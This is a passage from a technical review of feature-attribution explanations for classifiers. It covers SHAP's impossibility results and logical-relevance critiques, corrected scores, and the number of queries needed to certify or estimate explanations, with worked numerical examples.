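The applicant's output is 0.5 and the score is 0.05 under all three oracles, but slightly less debt lowers the risk of rejection under the rising oracle, makes no difference under the flat one and raises the risk under the falling one. Oracles that agree near the applicant can also get different scores. If the rising oracle stayed the same between 0.4 and 0.6 but went up to 1 at the right-hand end instead of down to 0.35, its average would be 0.58 and the score would be −0.08.

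The general proof works the same way. Given any behaviour within δ of the input and any target score, we can keep the function constant beyond δ on one side and give it a slope β beyond δ on the other. The average output changes in proportion to β, so some value of β produces the target. For the rising oracle, the score is −0.08β, and β = −0.625 gives 0.05.

This construction needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its present value, and part of the population must lie nearby but further than δ away. This excludes yes/no flags, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same argument to work for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces of any slope elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, which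 compute functions made of linear pieces, are rich enough.

Taken literally, the assumption about slopes excludes oracles that return probabilities, because a steep enough line leaves the range from 0 to 1. The three oracles in the table stay within that range, so limiting outputs to it narrows the choice of scores but does not remove the problem. For a label-only oracle that depends on one feature, the score is the applicant's label minus the share of the population with label 1. One cannot tell from this score how near the applicant is to the boundary without also knowing the shape of the rule.

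### From shared scores to a bound on tests

Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. A user has two hypotheses about the model, such as a null hypothesis that the output rises near the input and an alternative that it falls. A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

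Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p. According to the theorem, no test based on complete and linear scores can improve on that trade-off:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The proof uses two models, one from each hypothesis, built to have identical scores. The test cannot distinguish them, so it rejects with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. The bound applies to recourse, where the user asks whether to raise or lower a feature, and to finding spurious features, where the user asks whether the output responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Fokkema and others, who showed that scores can fail for recourse near a decision boundary. The newer theorem applies at any input that meets the assumptions.

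The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class. It does not imply that users will be wrong about half of the models they meet, because a single pair of models with the same scores is enough to establish the bound. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) explains why the class matters by counting equations. With d features, the SHAP scores and the output at the input give d equations, while the average outputs for the different sets of features are 2ᵈ − 1 unknowns. For the loan classifier, that makes four equations and fifteen unknowns. A user who already knows that the model belongs to a narrow class may be able to learn much more from the four equations.

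A narrow family of models does not by itself make the score reliable, however. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They ask how often the score at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope there. The slope is na − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/n. If the population has mean 0, the score is a(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1, which is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]). They take E[Xⁿ] to lie between 1/2 and 1, so this second threshold is above 2, and the signs differ at least whenever a is between 1/2 and 2. The probability that a falls in this range is 0.286, so the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of these models.

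Their statement of this result omits the condition that the population has mean 0, but the proof uses that condition and the result fails without it. Suppose n = 2 and the population is split equally between 0.8 and −0.8. E[X²] is 0.64, and the signs differ for about 31% of models. If the whole population is at 0.8, E[X²] is still 0.64, but the signs differ for only about 2%, because comparing x = 1 with a nearby input comes close to measuring the slope. Even in a family this simple, how misleading the sign is depends heavily on the population.

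### What escapes the theorem

In a linear model, where feature j has a constant slope bⱼ, its score is bⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Someone who knows the population mean can divide the score by xⱼ − E[Xⱼ] to recover the slope, unless the applicant's value equals the mean, in which case the score is 0 whatever the slope. The score's sign can differ from the slope's, since a feature with a positive slope gets a negative score for everyone below the mean. Linear models are also the easiest to understand without scores. A 2023 post on a statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, complains that the guarantees of explanation methods in general hold in simple settings and give little help with deep neural networks.

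Infinitesimal changes are another exception, but only for the slope. At the applicant's ratio, the three oracles in the table have slopes of 1, 0 and −1, so the slope distinguishes them. For any differentiable model, the slope correctly describes changes within some small enough distance, but that distance depends on the model and cannot be determined from the slope alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear scores remain unreliable even for arbitrarily small δ, because they still depend on outputs far from the input.

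Methods that lack completeness can fail in the same way. If the features are independent and the output depends on only one of them, COUNTER and the population version of the Banzhaf value also give that feature a score of f(x) − E[f(X)], which is 0.05 for all three oracles. Two queries, at ratios of 0.4 and 0.6, would distinguish the oracles. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct tests of this kind once the user has settled on a precise question.

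### The largest score for a logically irrelevant feature

A different objection to SHAP concerns abductive explanations, the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) presents a decision tree with four yes/no features. The tree returns 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of features 2, 3 and 4 is 1. Otherwise it returns 0. It could represent an alarm with a switch and three sensors, which sounds if it is on (feature 1 = 0) and exactly one sensor trips. In the input to explain, (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm is on and no sensor has tripped, so the output is 0 (silence).

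If all three sensors are quiet, the alarm stays silent whether it is switched on or off. If an explanation leaves out any one of them, that sensor might trip and set off the alarm. The only abductive explanation is therefore {2, 3, 4}, and feature 1, the switch, is logically irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang treat all sixteen inputs as equally likely when they compute the SHAP scores. The payoff depends only on how many sensors are known to be quiet and whether the switch is known to be on.

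| Sensors known to be quiet | Average output, switch unknown | Average output, switch on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, the switch is equally likely to come before all the sensors, after one, after two or after all three, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64 (about 0.172). Each sensor gets −23/192 (about −0.120). The four scores add up to −3/16, the gap between silence and the average output, as they should. But the logically irrelevant switch has the largest score in absolute value.

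This happens because logical relevance and SHAP use different rows of the table. The switch is logically irrelevant because it adds nothing once all three sensors are known to be quiet. SHAP gives that row a quarter of the weight and divides the rest among cases where at least one sensor is unknown. In those cases, an alarm known to be on is twice as likely to sound as one whose state is unknown.

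A defender of SHAP could argue that, because the switch has a positive score and the output is 0, the score might mean that the switch pushes towards the other output. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the switch plays no part in changing the output either. Every smallest change that makes the alarm sound involves a sensor and leaves the switch alone. That is correct, but the switch is still important in another sense. It determines whether the sensors matter at all, and its positive score reflects that. Tripping one sensor changes the output when the alarm is on, but no combination of sensors can change it when the alarm is off.

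### A zero score for a feature that matters

A logically relevant feature can also score 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes/no features. The classifier returns the value of feature 1 if feature 3 is 0, and the value of feature 2 if feature 3 is 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 and the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant. Their SHAP scores are 1/8, 3/8 and 0.

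The selector's SHAP score is zero because its contributions cancel. If only feature 1 is already known, learning that the selector points to feature 2 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. If only feature 2 is known, the same information raises it from 3/4 to 1. SHAP weights these two changes equally, and the selector's other contributions are 0.

Cancellation can hide an even more obvious effect when the output is a number. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses a model with two yes/no features that returns 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the model returns −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1, and changing it moves the output to 3/2, while changing feature 2 has no effect. Yet feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/4. Feature 1 scores 0 because learning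 its value raises the expected output by 1/4 if feature 2 is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 if feature 2 is known.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem about local behaviour does not strictly cover this case, because a criterion that a trial either applies or drops is a yes/no feature. But the two-feature model shows that the inference is invalid for yes/no features too.

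*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique from decision trees, whose outputs jump abruptly, to Lipschitz-continuous models, whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues give a family of such models with two features between 0 and 2 and a parameter α. At the input (1, 1), the value of feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1, yet integrating their formula for positive α gives a SHAP score of 0 for feature 1 and α for feature 2. Like Bilodeau and colleagues, they leave the behaviour of interest unchanged and adjust outputs elsewhere until the averages produce the desired scores.

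How often this happens is harder to establish. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features on all sixteen inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. This happens in about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature has the largest score, as in the alarm example, for at least one input in 1.9% of functions, but in fewer than 0.2% of pairs. These counts treat every function as equally likely, which is not how training selects classifiers.

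Huang and Marques-Silva then prove that the failures continue as the number of features grows. In an alarm with more sensors, the switch still gets the largest score. A selector between two copies of the same function, each with its own features, still scores 0 when the copies have matching inputs that give 1. The proofs show that such functions exist but give little information about how common they are. For an irrelevant feature with a nonzero score, they guarantee at least 2^(2^(n−1)) − n − 3 functions of n features. With four features, this guaranteed minimum is 249, whereas enumeration found 65,320. As n grows, the minimum approaches zero as a share of all functions.

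### Whether SHAP ought to track logical relevance

The natural reply is that none of these scores is a mistake. Lundberg and Lee defined the SHAP score through expected outputs over a population, without reference to abductive explanations or the direction of small changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) similarly says that its own negative result, which concerns models trained on strongly correlated features, is not a criticism of SHAP, because SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

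By contrast, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that if Shapley values measured importance correctly, they would be closely connected to the features that a rigorous selection method picks, and it uses abductive explanations as that method. Létoffé and colleagues go further and define a score as misleading if it is nonzero for a logically irrelevant feature or zero for a logically relevant one. The alarm proves that SHAP can be misleading under that definition, but otherwise shows only that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things.

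Part of the dispute is about what "influence" means. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. If "influence" means changing the payoff of at least one set of features, the claim is the null-player axiom, which SHAP satisfies. The switch changes seven of the eight payoffs it could change, so the axiom does not require it to score 0. The claim is false if "influence" means helping to guarantee or alter this particular output. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining the answers to database queries, takes the critique in this second sense, as showing that SHAP violates a different null axiom, one based on minimal explanations.

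The reply succeeds as a defence of the definition, but it does not help someone who reads a score of zero as "this feature had no effect", as the clinical-trial study did. A defence of SHAP in practice has to show that users can draw reliable conclusions from the scores. In their overview, Létoffé and colleagues quote one published defence that acknowledges the limitations but points to SHAP's extensive use and to discoveries in leading journals. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. The dispute also appears in the public reviews of *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, which was rejected in 2023 by NeurIPS, the conference that had published the SHAP paper. Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the reviews.

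### Corrected scores

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. A year later, with Létoffé, they placed the whole fault in the payoff and kept the Shapley value. Their main replacement is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the idea to Shapley and Shubik's 1954 measure of voting power. Features correspond to voters, and a set of features that guarantees the output corresponds to a winning coalition.

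Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is never negative and that it is zero exactly when the feature is logically irrelevant. Fixing more features never removes a guarantee, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. If a feature belongs to an abductive explanation, adding it to the other members creates the guarantee, so its score is positive. Conversely, if adding a feature to some set creates a guarantee, the enlarged set contains an abductive explanation, which must include the feature because the set gave no guarantee without it.

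| Example | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm: switch, then each sensor | 11/64, −23/192 | 0, 1/3 |
| Selector: features 1, 2, 3 | 1/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Two-feature model: features 1, 2 | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| Rejected loan applicant: D, H, L, P | 5/24, 2/24, 2/24, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 |

The loan applicant's corrected scores equal the Shapley values with the all-zero reference because a flag in that example can only count against the applicant. A set of flags therefore guarantees rejection exactly when it leads to rejection with all the others at 0. For the alarm, the two sets of scores differ. With a reference of (1, 1, 1, 1), the alarm's switch would get 1/4 and each sensor −1/12, so a different reference does not correct the ranking.

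Létoffé and colleagues also propose a correction that needs less computation. It replaces each output by 1 if it matches the output being explained and by 0 if it does not, and then computes ordinary SHAP scores. The scores then no longer depend on how the classes are numbered. For a classifier with only two outputs, 0 and 1, the correction changes at most the signs of the scores. In the alarm example, the switch's score goes from 11/64 to −11/64 and is still the largest in absolute value.

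The main correction therefore resolves the objection about logical relevance, by design, but not the objection about behaviour near the input. When a model depends on a single feature, that feature gets a corrected score of 1 as long as some value of it changes the output noticeably. If a change of 0.1 counts as noticeable, the score is 1 for the rising, flat and falling oracles, so the applicant still cannot tell from the score whether less debt would help.

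The corrected score also leaves out how common each kind of applicant is, which the SHAP score takes into account. Suppose the bank makes an exception for applicants who have a recent default but none of the other three flags, and approves them. Only one of the sixteen outputs changes, but a default no longer guarantees rejection by itself. For the applicant with all four flags, the corrected scores go from 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0 to 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12. They would change just as much if the exception applied to one person in a million. The SHAP scores would hardly change if almost everyone with a default also had another flag. Ignoring frequency is useful to someone who wants a guarantee or does not know the population, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what usually matters.

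Corrected scores can be much harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. For some restricted logical circuits, ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected ones is NP-hard. *Shapley Revisited* points out that no other formula can avoid this, because any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features also identifies the relevant ones, which is already NP-hard for very simple classes of classifiers. Given a complete truth table, the corrected scores can be computed in time polynomial in the table's size, but that size doubles with each added yes/no feature.

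For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore offer nuSHAP, which requires the guarantee to hold only within a sample of inputs, such as the training data. Using a sample can bring back the error the correction was meant to remove. In the earlier sample, which contained the rejected loan applicant and two approved applicants from unlisted postcodes, {P} counted as an abductive explanation. If one of the approved applicants has high debt only and the other low income only, the postcode and the default each get a corrected score of 5/12, and high debt and low income each get 1/12. The postcode's score is certain to return to 0 only when the sample covers the whole table.

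## Proofs about limited queries: how much can be learned from how many

The proofs about SHAP's gaps assume access to every output. Most people who query a classifier see only a small fraction of its outputs. What they can conclude depends on the question they ask and what they already know about the classifier.

### Proving, sampling and counting

Proving that the loan classifier ignores the postcode took all sixteen queries, and each additional yes/no feature doubles that number. With n such features, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature being tested. We have to check every pair, because the labels might differ only in the pair we skipped. For n = 30, there are 536,870,912 pairs, and each takes two queries.

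Random sampling gives a weaker answer with few queries. A feature's influence is the probability that changing it alters the label of a randomly drawn input. Suppose we draw m random inputs and pair each with a copy in which the feature is changed. If the influence is p, the probability that none of the pairs shows a change in label is (1 − p)ᵐ. For p = 0.01 and m = 300 this is 0.049. So if 300 random pairs show no change, the influence is below 1% with 95% confidence, however many features there are. Testing 100 features at once takes more draws, because any feature with an influence of 1% or more might show no change by chance. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5%, 757 random inputs are enough. Each takes 101 queries, one for the input itself and one for each changed feature.

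A feature with little influence can still decide a particular case. Suppose a bank rejects only applicants who have all ten of a set of flags, and each flag is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Changing one flag changes the decision only if the other nine are set, so each flag has an influence of 1/512. If we test 300 random pairs of applicants who differ only in that flag, there is a 56% chance that none will show its effect. But for an applicant with all ten flags, removing any one of them reverses the rejection, and one more query is enough to prove this for a given flag.

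Counting the possible answers gives a minimum number of queries. Suppose a classifier uses five of 100 features and we want to name them. There are 75,287,520 possible sets of five. A label-only oracle with two classes gives at most one bit per query, so 26 queries can produce at most 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 different sequences of answers, too few to tell all the sets apart. We therefore need at least 27 queries, however we choose them. If the oracle returns a probability rounded to two decimals, each query has 101 possible answers and the minimum drops to four.

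The number of queries needed can be much higher than this minimum. If the classifier rejects only one combination of the five used features, a random query has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting it, and every approval before that reveals very little. Finding a used feature is much easier once we have two inputs with different labels. We can change half of the features in which they differ, query the result, and pair it with whichever original input has a different label. If the inputs differ in 100 features, seven such queries are enough to reach a pair that differs in only one, which proves that the classifier uses that feature.

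### What the answers so far justify

After some queries, many classifiers may still fit the answers. Four yes/no features allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 two-class classifiers, and without other knowledge each new answer rules out half of those that remain. After fifteen queries to the loan classifier, two are left. The postcode matters in one of them, so we cannot yet claim that the bank ignores it. Confirming such a claim about every input requires the last answer, but we already know an average, the share of inputs the bank rejects, to within 1/16.

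*A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* expresses this idea in a formal logic. It represents a black box as the set of classifiers that fit what a person knows, and the person knows a claim only if it holds for all of them. New information removes classifiers from the set. In the paper's example, a conference judges papers on significance, originality, clarity and anonymity, and only 19 of the 65,536 possible classifiers satisfy the three rules that the author knows.

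Suppose the conference accepts her paper, which is significant, original and anonymous but unclear. That leaves 14 classifiers. One of them accepts any anonymous paper that is original or clear, so the abductive explanation is originality and anonymity. Another accepts any anonymous paper that is significant, so the explanation is significance and anonymity. No single set is an abductive explanation under both. The author knows that her paper's three merits together guarantee acceptance, because her rules imply that a clear version would be accepted too, but she can't tell which of the three she could drop.

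Two more queries might tell her. If the conference would accept a paper that is only original and anonymous, and reject one that is only anonymous, then originality and anonymity form an abductive explanation in every remaining classifier.

### Finding a guarantee

Her background rules save many queries, and complexity theory studies how many are needed. In that field, a certificate is a set of feature values that guarantees the output. In *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026), the function is known and each query reads one value of an unknown input, whereas with an oracle the input is known and the function is unknown.

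Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, count the queries to such an unknown function. If the function is monotone, meaning that raising a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, Angluin's method needs only n queries. For the rejected loan applicant, we would set each flag to 0 in turn and restore it if the bank then approves.

| Flag set to 0 | Flags still at 1 | Answer | Decision |
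|---|---|---|---|
| D | H, L, P | reject | leave D at 0 |
| H | L, P | approve | restore H |
| L | H, P | approve | restore L |
| P | H, L | reject | leave P at 0 |

After four queries, the method returns {H, L}, one of the applicant's two abductive explanations. Each query determines the bank's decision for a whole family of inputs. For example, if the bank rejects someone with only H and L, monotonicity implies that it also rejects everyone with H, L and any other flags. For thirty flags, the method takes thirty queries.

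Blanc and colleagues show that a different method finds a certificate in on the order of k⁸ log n queries when k features are enough for one. According to *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022), Gupta and Manoj later reduced this to the order of k log n, which is the best possible. The earlier method is mainly of theoretical interest, since k⁸ is 390,625 even for k = 5.

Without monotonicity, the number of queries must grow exponentially with k. The same is true of a monotone function if the examples are random instead of chosen, as they are for someone with only a list of past decisions. Seeing inside the classifier doesn't remove the difficulty in general either. *Certification with an NP Oracle* notes that even checking a proposed certificate is coNP-complete when given a compact description of the function, so no polynomial-time method can do this for all functions unless P = NP.

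### A direct test for continuous features

When features have a continuous range, no number of queries can cover every input, so one needs an assumption about how the output behaves between the queried inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. They then ask whether increasing a feature by up to δ raises the output by at least ε at some input, or never raises it at all.

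Their test draws n points at random from this range, queries them, and reports a response if any output is above the present one. It gives no false alarms, because an output that never rises can't trigger it, and so its specificity is 1. The formula for its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The fraction 2ε/(Lδ) comes from the smoothness assumption. If the output rises by ε at some point, it can't fall back to its present level within a distance of ε/L on either side, so a random query has a reasonable chance of landing on the rise. Without the assumption, the rise could be a spike too narrow for any fixed number of queries to find reliably.

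If p features may change together, the fraction becomes (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that contain a watermark, with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. Each query then succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, so the formula gives about 22,000 queries for a sensitivity of 90%. They report a sensitivity above 90% with roughly 20,000 queries.

That calculation is too optimistic for some models because it assumes that the region around the highest point lies entirely inside the range. If the output peaks where all ten features take their largest allowed values, the range cuts off half of the region's width in each feature. The chance per query then falls to 0.2¹⁰, and the test needs about 22 million queries for the same sensitivity.

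A regular grid does better in this example. We can try increases of 0.009, 0.025 and 0.041 in each feature, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries for all the combinations. Every point in the range is then less than 0.01 from some grid point in all ten features so, under the same assumption, a rise of 0.01 anywhere is certain to show up in at least one answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features for any method, even if the oracle also returns slopes. Their lower bound for the watermark example is 922 queries for 90% sensitivity without false alarms, and for twenty features it is almost 944,000. The test is practical for one feature or a few, which may be all that an applicant asking about debt needs.

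The queries alone cannot determine the Lipschitz constant L, because any finite set of answers also fits some steeper function. If the oracle returns only labels, its output jumps at every decision boundary, which violates the Lipschitz assumption. The proof of the impossibility theorem for SHAP still works if the models must be Lipschitz.

### Masked queries as a noisy channel

LIME and Kernel SHAP learn from masked queries, which keep some input features and replace the others with reference values. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) compare querying the classifier this way to sending a message over a noisy line. The message is the list of relevant features, each masked query is one use of the line, and the explanation method has to decode the answers.

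This analysis assumes that the output is the sum of the kept features' coefficients plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². Only k of the d coefficients are nonzero, and the task is to find which. If all sets of k features are equally likely, identifying the right one takes H = log₂ C(d, k) bits of information. With T queries, the explanation rate is R = H/T bits per query.

The capacity C is the largest average amount of information, in bits, that one answer can provide about the coefficients. For a given mask, that amount is

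½ log₂(1 + V/σ²)

if the noise-free answer is also normally distributed, where V is its variance. When V is fifteen times σ², an answer provides two bits. Karakaya and Ercetin adapt a 1957 theorem by Wolfowitz to show that if R stays above C, the probability of an error tends to 1 as the problem grows, whatever masks and decoding method one uses.

Reliable recovery of a sparse explanation, one with few relevant features, therefore needs roughly

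T > (k/C) log₂(d/k).

For a dense explanation, where all d coefficients matter, it needs roughly

T > (d/C) log₂(B/δ),

where B is the largest size a coefficient can have and δ is now the precision required. At two bits per query, finding five relevant features among 100 takes at least 14 queries by the exact count of sets. Estimating all 100 coefficients to a sixteenth of B takes at least 200.

Karakaya and Ercetin also argue that a decoder can succeed whenever R is below C. They tested this with twelve features, two of them relevant, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An exhaustive search for the best-fitting of all 66 pairs of features went from failure to success within a handful of queries, close to where their estimate of the information supplied passed the 6.04 bits required. Lasso, a regression that favours few nonzero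 coefficients and resembles LIME's, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares, which resembles Kernel SHAP's regression, needed the most. Until they had those extra queries, the two regressions failed to identify the relevant features even though the answers contained enough information to do so.

The image test used a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated oracle that returned the total brightness of the face region plus noise. With 800 queries, an explanation that divided the image into about 60 patches located the face, but one that treated about 10,000 pixels as separate features did not. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the true one well when there were well under 150 patches, but the match deteriorated sharply as the number of patches approached 300.

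That collapse is weaker evidence for an information limit than it seems. The decoder estimated a coefficient for every patch, and a linear fit becomes unreliable when it has as many unknowns as equations. Identifying five relevant patches takes about 22 bits when there are 60 patches and 34 bits when there are 300. Spread over 300 queries, 34 bits is only 0.11 bits per query. In a further run with Lasso as the decoder, the match deteriorated once the required information exceeded the paper's estimate of what the queries supplied. That agrees with the theory, but the outputs came from the same noisy linear model that the theory assumes.

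### How much depends on the noise

Most real oracles are deterministic. As σ approaches 0 in the capacity formula, C grows without limit and both lower bounds fall towards zero. At V/σ² = 1,000,000, the minimum for five features among 100 is already only three queries. The theorem therefore gives no useful lower bound for a noiseless oracle unless something else acts as noise.

Karakaya and Ercetin model the misfit, which is the difference between the classifier's output and the linear formula, as normally distributed noise, and call the resulting capacity a worst-case lower bound. But a lower bound on capacity can't establish that recovery is impossible, because that requires an upper bound on how much information the answers contain.

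Misfit also differs from noise in that repeating a query doesn't average it out. The equally weighted linear fit to the loan classifier is always off by 1/2 for someone with high debt and low income but no default. Adding a term for debt and income together removes this error completely. In another simulation, the oracle has no noise and its output includes products of features. Both linear decoders keep making errors even when the linear part of the output is strong. This shows a limit of linear decoders, not of all decoders.

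A separate problem with the claim that success is possible whenever R is below C is that C counts information about the sizes of the coefficients as well as about which features are relevant. In the twelve-feature simulation, no decoder can reliably identify the relevant pair of features from two queries, however little noise there is, even though each answer can provide up to 3.8 bits and only 6.04 are required. With two unknown coefficients, many different pairs can fit both answers exactly.

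For deterministic oracles, the simple counting bound is safer because it assumes nothing about noise or linearity. A two-class label carries at most one bit, and an answer with r possible values carries at most log₂ r bits. The broader advice to use fewer, larger patches when queries are scarce still holds, since a linear fit with more unknowns than equations has no unique solution without an added assumption such as sparsity.

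### The cost of SHAP scores

Computing exact SHAP scores can require querying the classifier on every input. The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], so if all inputs are equally likely, the exact scores and the label of x determine how many inputs the classifier labels 1. That count depends on the label of every input, so with a label-only oracle and no other knowledge of the classifier, exact scores require all 2ⁿ queries.

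Access to the internals helps for some classifiers, such as decision trees, because fast algorithms can then compute the exact scores. But Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that computing exact scores for neural networks is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

Estimating the credits takes far fewer queries than computing them exactly. In the sampling procedure based on random orders, each round changes a feature's credit by −1, 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random numbers, about 3,000 rounds are enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. With thirty features, each round takes 31 queries, so the total is about 93,000. Getting the error below 0.01 takes 25 times as many. Even an error of 0.01 may be too large,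 because if thirty features share a gap of 0.3 equally, each scores only 0.01.

Recent methods use queries more efficiently. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why it helps to evaluate each set of features together with its complement, the set of all the others. Any payoff is the sum of an "even" part, which is the same for a set and its complement, and an "odd" part, which changes sign between them. The even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values, because reversing the order in which features join gives each feature the opposite change, and the two changes cancel. Only the odd part affects the scores, and paired evaluations separate it from the even part.

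Their method, OddSHAP, first fits decision trees to the sampled payoffs to find important combinations of features. It then fits a formula containing only odd-sized combinations and computes that formula's scores exactly. The table compares its mean squared error with those of random orders and two methods from 2025: LeverageSHAP, which improves Kernel SHAP's linear fit, and RegressionMSR, which fits decision trees and corrects for their errors. Each method evaluated about 100 feature sets per feature.

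| Data | Features | Random orders | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Errors are comparable only within a row, because the outputs have different scales. Random orders give an error 13 to 60 times as large as OddSHAP's. Their squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so they would need about 13 to 60 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP's error.

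One evaluation can require many queries. For the tabular data, Fumagalli and colleagues filled in the missing features from 50 background records and averaged the outputs, so the 2,281 evaluations for the cancer data took about 114,000 model queries. The errors measure the distance to the exact scores computed with those 50 records as background, which may differ from the scores for the whole population.

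A stronger assumption can save more queries if it is correct. One competing method assumes that no combination of five or more features has an effect of its own. Its error is less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on the cancer data, where the model consists of decision trees, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on the film reviews, where the model is a neural network.

Someone who can only query a classifier usually has no exact scores to compare with, and a single run of an estimator may give no indication of its error. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's scores, but it needs the network's weights. It divides the feature sets into groups and bounds the payoff for all the sets in a group at once. They obtained exact scores on tabular data with up to 2²⁵ feature sets. An image divided into 64 blocks has 2⁶⁴ sets, but they needed only 34 seconds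 for it because the payoff was constant over large groups.

These exact scores also let researchers check estimators on larger neural networks. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as in earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR, a tree-based method from the same 2025 work as RegressionMSR, was erratic across datasets, though it had done well on tree models. Users therefore can't assume that an estimator that is accurate on one kind of model will be accurate on another.

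### Certifying where an explanation holds

An accurate score still describes only one input, and the user may want to know how far from that input an explanation remains valid. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) try to answer this with queries. They take an explanation that makes predictions, such as LIME's linear formula, and measure its fidelity by how well those predictions match the classifier's. They then look for the largest cube around the input in which fidelity never falls below a chosen threshold.

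Their algorithm tests a small cube first. If it finds no violation, it doubles the width and queries only the newly added part. If it finds one, it tries a width between the last one that passed and the one that failed. Suppose a bank rejects everyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 0.4, and the explanation for an applicant at 0.6 is "rejected". Cubes that extend 0.1 and 0.2 on either side of the applicant pass. At 0.4, the new part runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1, and half of it is approvals. Ten random queries in the new part would miss all the approvals less than once in 1,000 attempts. The search then narrows towards the correct distance of 0.2.

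With Q uniform random queries, the probability of finding a point whose fidelity is within ε of the worst in the region is at least

1 − exp(−Q × F),

where F is the share of the region with such low fidelity. If F is 1%, 300 queries succeed about 95% of the time, much as in the test for influence. But F depends on the classifier, and the user doesn't know it. If an explanation of ten features fails only where all ten are in the top fifth of their ranges, F is about one in ten million, and 1,000 queries will almost certainly certify the region by mistake.

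Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore also propose an adaptive search. It samples around several centres, keeps the half of them with the lowest fidelity, and repeats this with more queries around those that remain. This helps when fidelity declines gradually towards a failure, but much less when fidelity is simply right or wrong, as it can be with a label-only oracle, because the search then has no sign that a failure is near until a query lands on it.

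## Unknown population: how far the scores move

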